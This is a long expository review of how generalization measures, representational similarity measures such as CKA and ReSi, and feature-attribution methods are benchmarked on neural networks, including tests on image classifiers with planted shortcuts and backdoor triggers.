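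| 9 (final) | CIFAR-10, altered during training | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averaged 22.9 on the final tasks. Assuming it was equally accurate in every group, it ordered about 87% of pairs correctly on the flowers task and 68% on the clothing task. Both are well above chance, but the measure scored zero on the first public task.

The margin measure was ahead on all four public and leaderboard tasks but averaged only 13.9 on the final tasks. If the leaderboard had decided the contest, the margin measure would have ranked above the eventual winner, so it was worthwhile to keep whole sets of models hidden.

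The organisers released the models afterwards, and other researchers soon improved on some of the results. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained a network to generate imitation images and measured each classifier's accuracy on them. On tasks with CIFAR-10 or with one common type of architecture, this method beat all top three teams by a large margin. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that the method is useful in practice but does not connect generalization to any characteristic of the model. A high score on this benchmark shows only that a measure predicts the gap, which is less than the theorists had hoped for.

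### Averages and worst cases

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the 2019 study's use of averages. They argued that a satisfactory theory has to make reasonable predictions in every setting it is meant to cover. A measure that is always right in 90 settings and always wrong in 10 has an average error of only 10%, which hides its consistent failure in those 10 settings. Two of the researchers, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, also helped organise the competition.

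Dziugaite and colleagues trained 10,000 networks, varying depth, width, learning rate, image dataset and number of training images, with ten seeds for each of 1,000 combinations. They defined a setting as a pair of combinations that differ in one factor, such as two blocks of layers versus three. Pairing each of the ten networks from one combination with each of the ten from the other gives 100 comparisons. The *sign-error* of a measure is the share of these comparisons in which it wrongly orders the two networks' generalization gaps, with larger differences counting for more. Dziugaite and colleagues took the maximum sign-error over settings, whereas the 2019 approach amounts to taking the average.

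By that standard, all 24 measures they tested failed completely, because each was wrong every time in at least one setting. The measures did particularly badly when network depth changed, but most predicted the effect of changing the number of training images well. A few norm-based measures increased with more training images even though the generalization gap shrank, mostly in small, shallow networks.

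Scoring a measure by its maximum error over so many settings is a severe test, because failing in one setting hurts the score as much as failing in a hundred. Dziugaite and colleagues start from this maximum, but also report how errors are distributed and where they occur. For example, when network depth changed, most of the failures of one promising sharpness measure came from networks trained on CIFAR-10. When only networks trained on house-number images were included, path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth.

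They also discarded settings in which the difference between the gaps was too small to distinguish from noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 settings where width changed. The 2019 study had no such filter, which may help explain its low scores for width, where even the noisy copy of the true gap scored only 0.316.

The objection also applies to conditional mutual information. It takes a minimum over sets of factors, but within each set it still averages over the factors' values, which can hide a failure at one depth. The 2019 study also conditioned on at most two factors at once, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that three or more could together produce a misleading association. Conditioning on all the factors would not solve this, because each group would then contain only one model, with no others to compare it to.

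### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has continued with newer networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on pictures of clothing and changed one training choice at a time. With one optimizer, path norm fell steadily from about 100,000 as they added training images. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it to 100,000 or more, and from there it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error barely differed among the three setups.

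The trend depends on the optimizer, which qualifies the good results for training-set size in 2020. Dziugaite and colleagues had trained every network with the same optimizer, so they could not have detected this dependence.

A measure from the PAC-Bayes family, which combines the size of the weights with their tolerance of random disturbance, was less sensitive to the training recipe. But it gave nearly the same values for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10. An analysis of one dataset at a time, like that of 2019, cannot detect this failure. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. The bound closely tracked the difficulty of the dataset, but it does not depend on the optimizer, so it cannot explain differences caused by how a network was trained.

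Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, are more optimistic. They suspect that the 2019 study lost information by combining sharpness and weight size into one number, so they treat the two separately. They predict that a network that is both less sharp and less complex than another has the smaller generalization gap, and they count how often this prediction is wrong. Of the sixteen pairs of measures they tested, suitable pairs explained generalization well across a range of architectures, optimizers and datasets, though some cases remained unexplained. Measuring sharpness with larger disturbances of the weights often worked much better than using the tiny ones that classical sharpness assumes.

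Their error rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores because it leaves out pairs in which one network is sharper and the other more complex. The method makes no prediction for those pairs, which may well be the hardest, whereas a measure that returns a single number has to rank them too.

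## Testing measures of similarity between networks

A generalization measure describes one network at a time, but researchers also want to compare networks, for example to find out whether two training runs produced the same internal processing, or how much further training changed a model. A *representational similarity measure* compares the networks' activations. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes while processing their inputs quite differently.

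To use a similarity measure, we give the same n inputs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This yields two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The measure takes the two matrices and returns a single number. It can't subtract one matrix from the other, because the layers may have different numbers of neurons. Even in two networks of the same design, the fifth neuron of one has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of the other.

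### Centered kernel alignment

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, avoids this problem by comparing inputs with inputs. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), counts it among the most widely used measures. To calculate it, first subtract each neuron's average activation. Then, for every pair of inputs, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. The results form an n × n matrix for each network, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, with large entries for pairs of inputs that have similar activations. These matrices have the same size however many neurons the layers have, so we can compare them entry by entry:

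CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the pattern of similarities among the inputs is the same in both networks.

Suppose that two networks with two neurons each give these activations for four photographs:

| Photograph | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
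|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat outdoors | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Dog indoors | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Dog outdoors | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Network A mainly separates cats from dogs, and network B mainly separates indoors from outdoors. For the two cats, the entry in K is 3 · 3 + 1 · (−1) = 8, and the entry in L is 1 · 1 + 3 · (−3) = −8. Over all 16 entries, ⟨K, L⟩ is 288, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are both √1312, so CKA is 288/1312, or about 0.22.

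An older technique, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sums of neurons in one network that correlate most strongly with weighted sums in the other. Both networks encode both distinctions, so the correlations are perfect and CCA gives a similarity of 1.

Which score is right depends on what we want to know. The next layer of network B could undo the difference in scale by adjusting its weights, which is a reason to ignore scale, as CCA does. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against ignoring it, because training depends on scale and networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on their largest directions of variation. They also proved that a measure that ignores every difference the next layer could undo this way can't distinguish between layers with at least as many independent neurons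 as there are inputs. They preferred CKA, which ignores only rotations and changes of overall scale, but called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count.

A benchmark has to infer which pairs of networks should be more alike, because it can't check a score against their true similarity. It can infer this from a factor used to generate the networks or from their measured behaviour.

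### Matching layers and predicting accuracy

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA, the version described above, identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's, was right 45.4% of the time. Five variants of CCA were right between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for guessing.

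This large gap partly reflects the choice of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, every measure did clearly better than chance, and one of the CCA variants was among the best. The test also relies on the seed having little effect on what a layer computes.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, questioned that assumption. They wanted a measure to respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. They began with two informal checks on BERT, a language model from Google. One compared models that differed only in their seed. The seventh layer of one model was less similar to the seventh layer of another than to any other layer of its own model, according to projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant that gives more weight to important correlations.

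CKA did better on that check but badly on the other, which removed information from a layer. The *principal components* of a layer are the directions in which its activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. Ding and colleagues deleted them one by one, starting with the smallest, until, by the measure being tested, the damaged layer was further from the original than a model with another seed was. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, by which point a simple classifier that used the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63% (chance is 50%). With PWCCA, they had to delete only about 55%, and accuracy was still 75%.

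CKA can miss a lot because large activations dominate the sums it computes. In the example of the four photographs, deleting network A's second neuron removes everything the network encodes about indoors and outdoors, yet the CKA between the damaged and original networks is still 0.99.

For a more exact test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate model in a set as a reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between each other model's distance from it and the difference in their accuracy. These are some of the results:

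| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.568 | 0.551 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Sentences with numbers | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.071 |

*Orthogonal Procrustes*, a method from the 1960s, rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It was never the best measure in these four rows, but it was close to the best in the first three. No measure worked in the last row or on image classifiers that differed only in their seed, so Ding and colleagues offered these cases as a challenge for future measures.

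The third row complicates the layer-matching test. All 100 models there came from the same base model and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, the measure most sensitive to seeds, tracked those differences best, so some of what had looked like noise was a real difference between models.

### The ReSi benchmark

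Each of these tests covered only a few measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) observe in *ReSi* that researchers proposing a new measure have often judged it by a new criterion and ignored earlier ones. Their benchmark applies the same six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures classify the nodes of a graph (for example, papers linked by citations), three process language, and seven classify images.

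The ground truth for these tests can come from two sources. *Grounding by prediction* uses measured behaviour, on the assumption that if two models give different outputs, their representations should differ too. Ding's correlations are an example. In *grounding by design*, the experimenter makes groups of models or layers that ought to be alike within a group and different between groups, as in Kornblith's layer matching.

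| Test | What varies | What a good measure should show | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Seed | Less similarity when accuracies differ more | Prediction |
| Output difference | Seed | Less similarity when individual predictions differ more | Prediction |
| Label randomization | Share of random training labels | More similarity within a group | Design |
| Shortcut | How often a planted clue gives the right label | More similarity within a group | Design |
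| Augmentation | Amount of distortion in the training data | More similarity within a group | Design |
| Layer order | Depth within one network | More similarity between nearby layers | Design |

Both prediction tests use ten models, which form 45 pairs, for each combination of architecture and dataset. All the tests except layer order use the last hidden layer, whose activations directly determine the model's output.

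### Random labels and planted shortcuts

In the label-randomization test, Klabunde and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones. A network can only memorize random labels, so one trained on them should represent its inputs differently from one that learned real categories. For the image classifiers, they trained five models at each of five levels of randomization, from 0 to 100%. They checked the models' accuracy and kept the groups at 0, 50 and 75%, which formed clearly separate clusters.

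Fifteen models remain. Take any two from the same group, with representations R and R′, and a third from another group, with representation R\*. A measure m passes this comparison if

m(R, R\*) < m(R, R′)

so that the two models trained alike are also the more similar pair. The *conformity rate* is the share of all such comparisons that a measure passes, and guessing gives about 0.5.

Klabunde and colleagues also report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Each group of five models has 10 pairs within it and 50 pairs with the other ten models. The similarity measure ranks these 60 pairs from most to least similar. For each within-group pair, one can calculate what share of the pairs up to that point in the ranking are within-group. The AUPRC is close to the average of these 10 shares. It is 1 if all the within-group pairs come first, and about 10/60, or 0.17, if the measure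 can't distinguish them from the other pairs. With only two groups, as in some of the language tests, that baseline rises to 0.29.

The shortcut test follows the same steps. For image classifiers, the shortcut is a small coloured dot at a random place in the picture, with one colour assigned to each class. One group of models is trained on images where the dot's colour always matches the class, a second on images where it matches 75% of the time, and a third on images where the colour is random. For BERT, the shortcut is a special token in front of the sentence, and for graph networks it is an extra set of input features.

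Klabunde and colleagues then record activations on test inputs with random clues. A network that relies on the dot will group pictures by the dot's colour, while one that ignores it will still group them by what they show. The researchers use accuracy to check whether models depend on the dot, because those that do perform worse once it carries no information. They left out groups of models that this check did not separate clearly, including those with 25% and 50% correct dots.

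### No measure did well throughout

The table gives the AUPRC of five measures for one architecture in each domain: GraphSAGE on a network of Flickr photographs, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. All six columns have three groups, so the baseline is 0.17.

| Measure | Random labels, graph | Random labels, language | Random labels, images | Shortcut, graph | Shortcut, language | Shortcut, images |
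|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Difference of distance matrices | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

*Jaccard similarity* finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. The measure in the last row calculates the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and compares the two sets of distances directly.

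Most measures separated the image classifiers by shortcut perfectly or almost perfectly. On BERT, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. CKA scored 0.87 with the same film reviews on SmolLM2, a newer and larger model, so the measures are not weak on language models in general.

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture, and no measure came first in all three domains of language, images and graphs. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, was the best for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes was in the top half in every domain, which supports Ding's earlier finding that it is consistent.

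The layer-order test helps explain PWCCA's poor results in 2019, when it could not match layers across seeds. PWCCA ordered the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly by distance, with a correlation of 1.00. It evidently responds to depth, but even more to a change of seed. Its correlation for ResNet-18 was only 0.11, so how well it orders layers depends on the architecture.

The accuracy test gave the least stable results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CKA had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy differences for a large vision transformer and −0.17 for a smaller version of the same design. Ten models that differ only in their seed sometimes vary so little in accuracy that there is little to predict. The 45 pairs also share the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 45 independent comparisons would. Similarity measures often correlated more strongly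 with differences in individual predictions than with differences in accuracy. For BERT on film reviews, Jaccard similarity had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy differences and 0.54 with differences in the predicted probabilities.

Small choices in how a measure is calculated also matter. Klabunde and colleagues included a second version of Procrustes that differs only in not rescaling the activations to a standard overall size. In the random-label test on BERT, this version scored 0.86, while the usual one scored 0.49. The size of the activations apparently indicates how much a model has memorized, and rescaling removes that information.

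### What a failed test means

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot fully control what models learn". Two models may behave identically but compute their outputs differently, like the small transformers that learned different rules for judging parentheses. If a group in ReSi contained such a mixture, a measure that correctly detected it would receive a lower score.

The random-label test on graphs may contain a case of this. Ten of the 24 measures score 0.42 or 0.43 on GraphSAGE. A measure scores about 0.42 if one group comes out perfectly coherent, the members of another come out less similar to each other than to any outside model, and the remaining group falls in between. The incoherent group is probably the one with fully random labels. Each seed had its own random labels, so the five models in that group memorized five different sets of answers. There is little reason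 to expect them to represent a given node similarly, even though they had the same training recipe.

One measure that did well on these models, scoring 0.90, compares only how evenly each network's activations are spread out. Two networks that have memorized different labels could easily match in that respect. The measure can therefore detect that both have memorized something without showing that they process any input in the same way. Checking accuracy shows that the groups behave differently, but the test also requires the models within each group to be alike internally, which accuracy doesn't establish.

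When a measure fails a test, the other measures' scores on the same models help to explain why. In the shortcut test on GraphSAGE, PWCCA scored 0.43 while CKA, Procrustes and several others scored 1.00. The activations therefore contained the difference between the groups, and PWCCA is poor at finding it. The shortcut test on BERT is harder to interpret because all 24 measures did badly or only moderately well. The measures may be weak, or the groups may not differ much in the layer examined.

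Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups with clearly different accuracy, so a measure could get a perfect score on the shortcut test by picking up some other effect of being more or less accurate. A perfect score shows that the measure can separate these groups without labels, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the measure would recognize reliance on a shortcut in two models of equal accuracy.

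### Measures and uses outside the benchmark

*RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why one form of training causes less forgetting than another, describes a variant of CKA called CKNNA. It uses the same formula as CKA but counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. CKNNA thus combines CKA, which did best on language in ReSi, with the comparison of nearest neighbours used by the measures that did well on images and graphs. Whether it does well in all three domains is an open question, because ReSi's 24 measures don't include it.

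Researchers also use similarity measures to compare models of different kinds of data, such as an image model and a language model. ReSi's six tests compare models only within one domain, which Klabunde and colleagues name as a gap to fill. A test across domains would be hard to ground, because the two models share neither a training recipe nor a set of outputs. Developers of new measures for a single domain can run the six tests without training any models, because the trained models and code are public.

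## Testing explanations on image classifiers that use a known shortcut

The similarity measures in the last section can separate models that rely on a planted clue from models that don't, but they can't show what the clue is. An explanation of a model's output should be able to show this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two well-known cases, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Cases like these gave explanation methods a reputation for exposing shortcuts, but it's less clear whether someone who had never thought of the tag would have noticed it in an explanation.

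### How feature attribution works

For an image, a feature-attribution method gives every pixel a score, and the simplest method takes it from the gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for a class, pixel i receives

|∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. *Integrated gradients* starts from a reference image x′, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the way to the real one:

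(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

*Guided backpropagation* traces the score back through the network but drops negative gradients. *Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes, so it needs no gradients.

Two explanation maps can represent different quantities, so they can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Testing the methods on models trained with and without a planted shortcut can show which methods reveal it.

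### Paired models with a planted cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this test on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. The three cues were a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

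Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, so they also measured each model's reliance. For a cue that goes with class j,

score = P( model answers j once the cue is added | model did not answer j before )

They called a model spurious if this score exceeded 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. They trained five models of each kind with different seeds and averaged the results.

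They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was feature attribution, using all the methods above except occlusion. The second was *TCAV*, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing a tag. The third ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the model's error for a given test image.

For attribution maps, they measured agreement with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

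| Maps compared | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal map, images with the cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal model, images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal model, images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The ideal map highlights the cue and nothing else. The first row should therefore be high and the other two low.

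### Confirming a suspected cue

The first row covers the case where an engineer already suspects the cue and has images that contain it. All four attribution methods highlighted the tag to some extent, and guided backpropagation did so best, but none detected the blur. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it did not detect the blur.

Even a highlighted tag is weak evidence, because the maps also highlighted it in models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for spurious models and 0.76 for normal ones, so an engineer who looked only at how strongly the tag was highlighted would have suspected the normal models.

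The ideal map is open to question. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag is enough to change the model's answer, but the model may still use the bones when both are present, so a map that highlights some of each might be correct.

### Finding an unsuspected cue

The second row covers an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps give no reliable warning in this situation. The guided backpropagation results clearly support this conclusion, since the maps from the two kinds of model look much alike. The gradient's 0.37 is harder to interpret. It counts as weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ, but the results don't include the similarity between two normal models with different seeds. Without that, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the cue. Either way, the difference wouldn't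 help an engineer who has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

TCAV can test only the concepts a user thinks of. When Adebayo and colleagues tested it on the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, they found no significant difference between models that relied on the tag and models that didn't. A method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. The ranking of training images worked if the test image contained the cue, so the user again has to know what to look for.

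They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
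|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools fail when the cue is unknown. The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the tools. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, unwarned participants rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. The warning didn't widen that gap, but with TCAV it lowered both ratings. The explanations seem to have made people uneasy about the spurious model without giving them enough reason to reject it.

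### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied within the year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, first criticising the SSIM metric. In their comparison, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching the ideal, against 1.000 for a perfect map. SSIM values are therefore hard to interpret on their own, at least for simple images like theirs.

They proposed replacing the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could classify each explanation from the remaining 60 models as coming from a spurious or normal model, where guessing would be right half the time.

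Using integrated gradients maps, the classifier was right 99 to 100% of the time on one set of shapes and 72 to 83% on another. On the first set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although a person sees nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

So the information is present, and it could be detected in this experiment because there was a large population of models, with new seeds held back for testing. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of models with the same cue it had to detect, and an engineer facing an unknown cue has no such examples. A harder version would train the classifier on models with square and stripe cues and test it on models with noise cues.

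Newer tools search for unknown cues directly. *UNBOX* (2026) looks for text prompts that generate images a classifier labels with high confidence, so the prompts can include cues nobody had named. It gives examples of the cues it finds, but we can't tell from these how often the method misses one. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) locates shortcuts within images but starts from attributes the user already knows are sensitive.

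### The same images with different labels

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests attribution methods specifically for false alarms. Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7% and slightly raised the second's, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels much higher scores in the first network than in the second.

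TCAV and GradCAM, a gradient method that works on the network's last convolutional layer, showed the largest contrast between the two networks. Guided backpropagation drew the object's edges in both. That helps explain its results on the hospital tag, where it was best at highlighting a cue the model used but also tended to highlight one the model didn't use. The methods' ranking varied across tests. The plain gradient was among the best at giving a pasted object less weight than the scenery it covered, but it showed little contrast between networks.

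Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers in which a dog appeared in every image of one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog always appeared in bamboo forests. If it appears nowhere else, it identifies the bamboo forest, and if it appears everywhere, it is useless. They expected reliance on the dog to decline as it became more common. They checked by removing the dog from the bamboo forests:

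| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The loss stayed between 14 and 21 points up to six classes and then fell to almost zero. The models' reliance on the dog apparently dropped in one step, even though the data changed gradually. Yang and Kim sensibly compared the attribution methods with the measured loss as well as with the design. However, they had only one network at each setting, so the drop might have come at a different point with another seed.

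### Twelve backdoors in one network

Training many models takes a lot of compute. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead planted twelve backdoors in a single ResNet-50. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image a "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph containing it a "cicada". Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

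They first ran 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch and measured how well each attribution map matched the patch's position. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion consistently outperformed the edge detector.

Attribution can't help a user who has no image containing the trigger, so the study also tested nine methods that synthesize images from scratch to provoke a chosen output. 1,000 people viewed the results and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even the best methods led people to the right answer less than half the time, and none worked when the trigger was a style.

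This test comes closer to finding an unknown cue than the earlier ones, but the methods were given the wrong answer to provoke, and participants chose from eight options that included the true trigger. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn backdoors strongly, which may make backdoors easier to find than real faults.

They present the single network as an advantage, since the whole benchmark needs only one training run. It also keeps the network the same for every trigger. The drawback is that there is no matching clean network. A method that produced a convincing fork for the cicada class of any network, even a clean one, would get a perfect score, and the benchmark could not reveal the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues could measure false alarms only because they had normal models.

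The twelve triggers also share one set of weights, so they aren't independent trials. Any peculiarity of that network affects them all, and one trigger may interfere with the search for another. Casper and colleagues put the standard error of their survey results at no more than five percentage points, but that accounts for variation among the people surveyed, not among networks. They did repeat the attribution test on a second architecture. The network had also learned some triggers better than others. The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100% of images and the natural objects on only 31 to 43%, so a failure to find the fork may partly reflect a weak backdoor. Planting each trigger in several networks, and including clean networks for comparison, would separate these effects.

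### Ground truth in the data and in the model

Another kind of benchmark requires fewer resources and takes its ground truth from the images alone. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses images in which a network must tell a T-shaped figure from an L-shaped one against a noisy background. The correct explanation consists of the pixels that make up the figures. The paper tests 16 explanation methods on three types of network. When the figures could move and rotate and the background noise was smooth, an edge filter beat nearly all the methods.

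But does that mean the explanations misdescribed the networks? Consider two pixels, where the label y is +1 or −1 and n is random noise:

x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n

The second pixel carries no information about the label, so it should score zero under the XAI-TRIS rule. But a network that computes x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and is always right. Its gradient is equally large for both pixels, which correctly describes what the network does. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and Clark and colleagues chose smooth backgrounds because they create such variables. They count attributions to suppressors as errors, since a user may assume that a highlighted pixel is related to the label. This requirement is fair when the aim is to learn about the world, but not when it is to audit the network. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) calls these two aims data-centric and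 model-centric attribution.

A model may also ignore a cue that is present in the data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would therefore leave the centre blank, which would be scored as a mistake in a benchmark based on the data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a similar result for sound: classifiers learned to use background sounds in four planted pairings, such as birds with wind, but showed no sign of having learned to associate dogs with clocks. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only some of the planted pixels, and one of their metrics accounts for this by measuring only the share of attribution that falls outside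 the planted pixels.

There are several ways to establish what the model itself uses. One is to measure it, as Adebayo and colleagues did. Another is to leave the model no alternative. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave photographs of birds random labels and then altered only the positive ones, for instance with a watermark. If each label survives with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

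max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a model that ignores the alteration can do no better than chance, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution for these models should have fallen on the altered region, but no method consistently put it there. The best method, SHAP, put an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image.

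Zhou and colleagues noticed that a model can also use the absence of a watermark, so highlighting the place where one would have been is correct. Some earlier benchmarks counted this as an error.

### Networks with specified behaviours

The most direct way to know what a model uses is to set its weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues did this with a 17-layer network that counts pixels of given colours. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a collection of small tests, modelled on the unit tests programmers use to check one function at a time. Each of its tabular datasets comes with a hand-built network that does one specific thing, such as letting one feature cancel another.

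Their image tests use trained networks instead. In one dataset, shapes appear equally often on every background, and in the other, certain shapes favour certain backgrounds. They trained five networks of each type on each dataset and measured the share of attribution that fell on the shape:

| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
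|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

All three methods gave the background more weight when it was informative, as they should. But nobody measured separately how much each network relied on the background, so there is no correct value to compare 0.52 with. The shares for the imbalanced convolutional networks varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.24. Some of those networks may have used the background much more than others, or the methods may have been inconsistent. The same doubt applies to the transformers' lower scores on balanced images.

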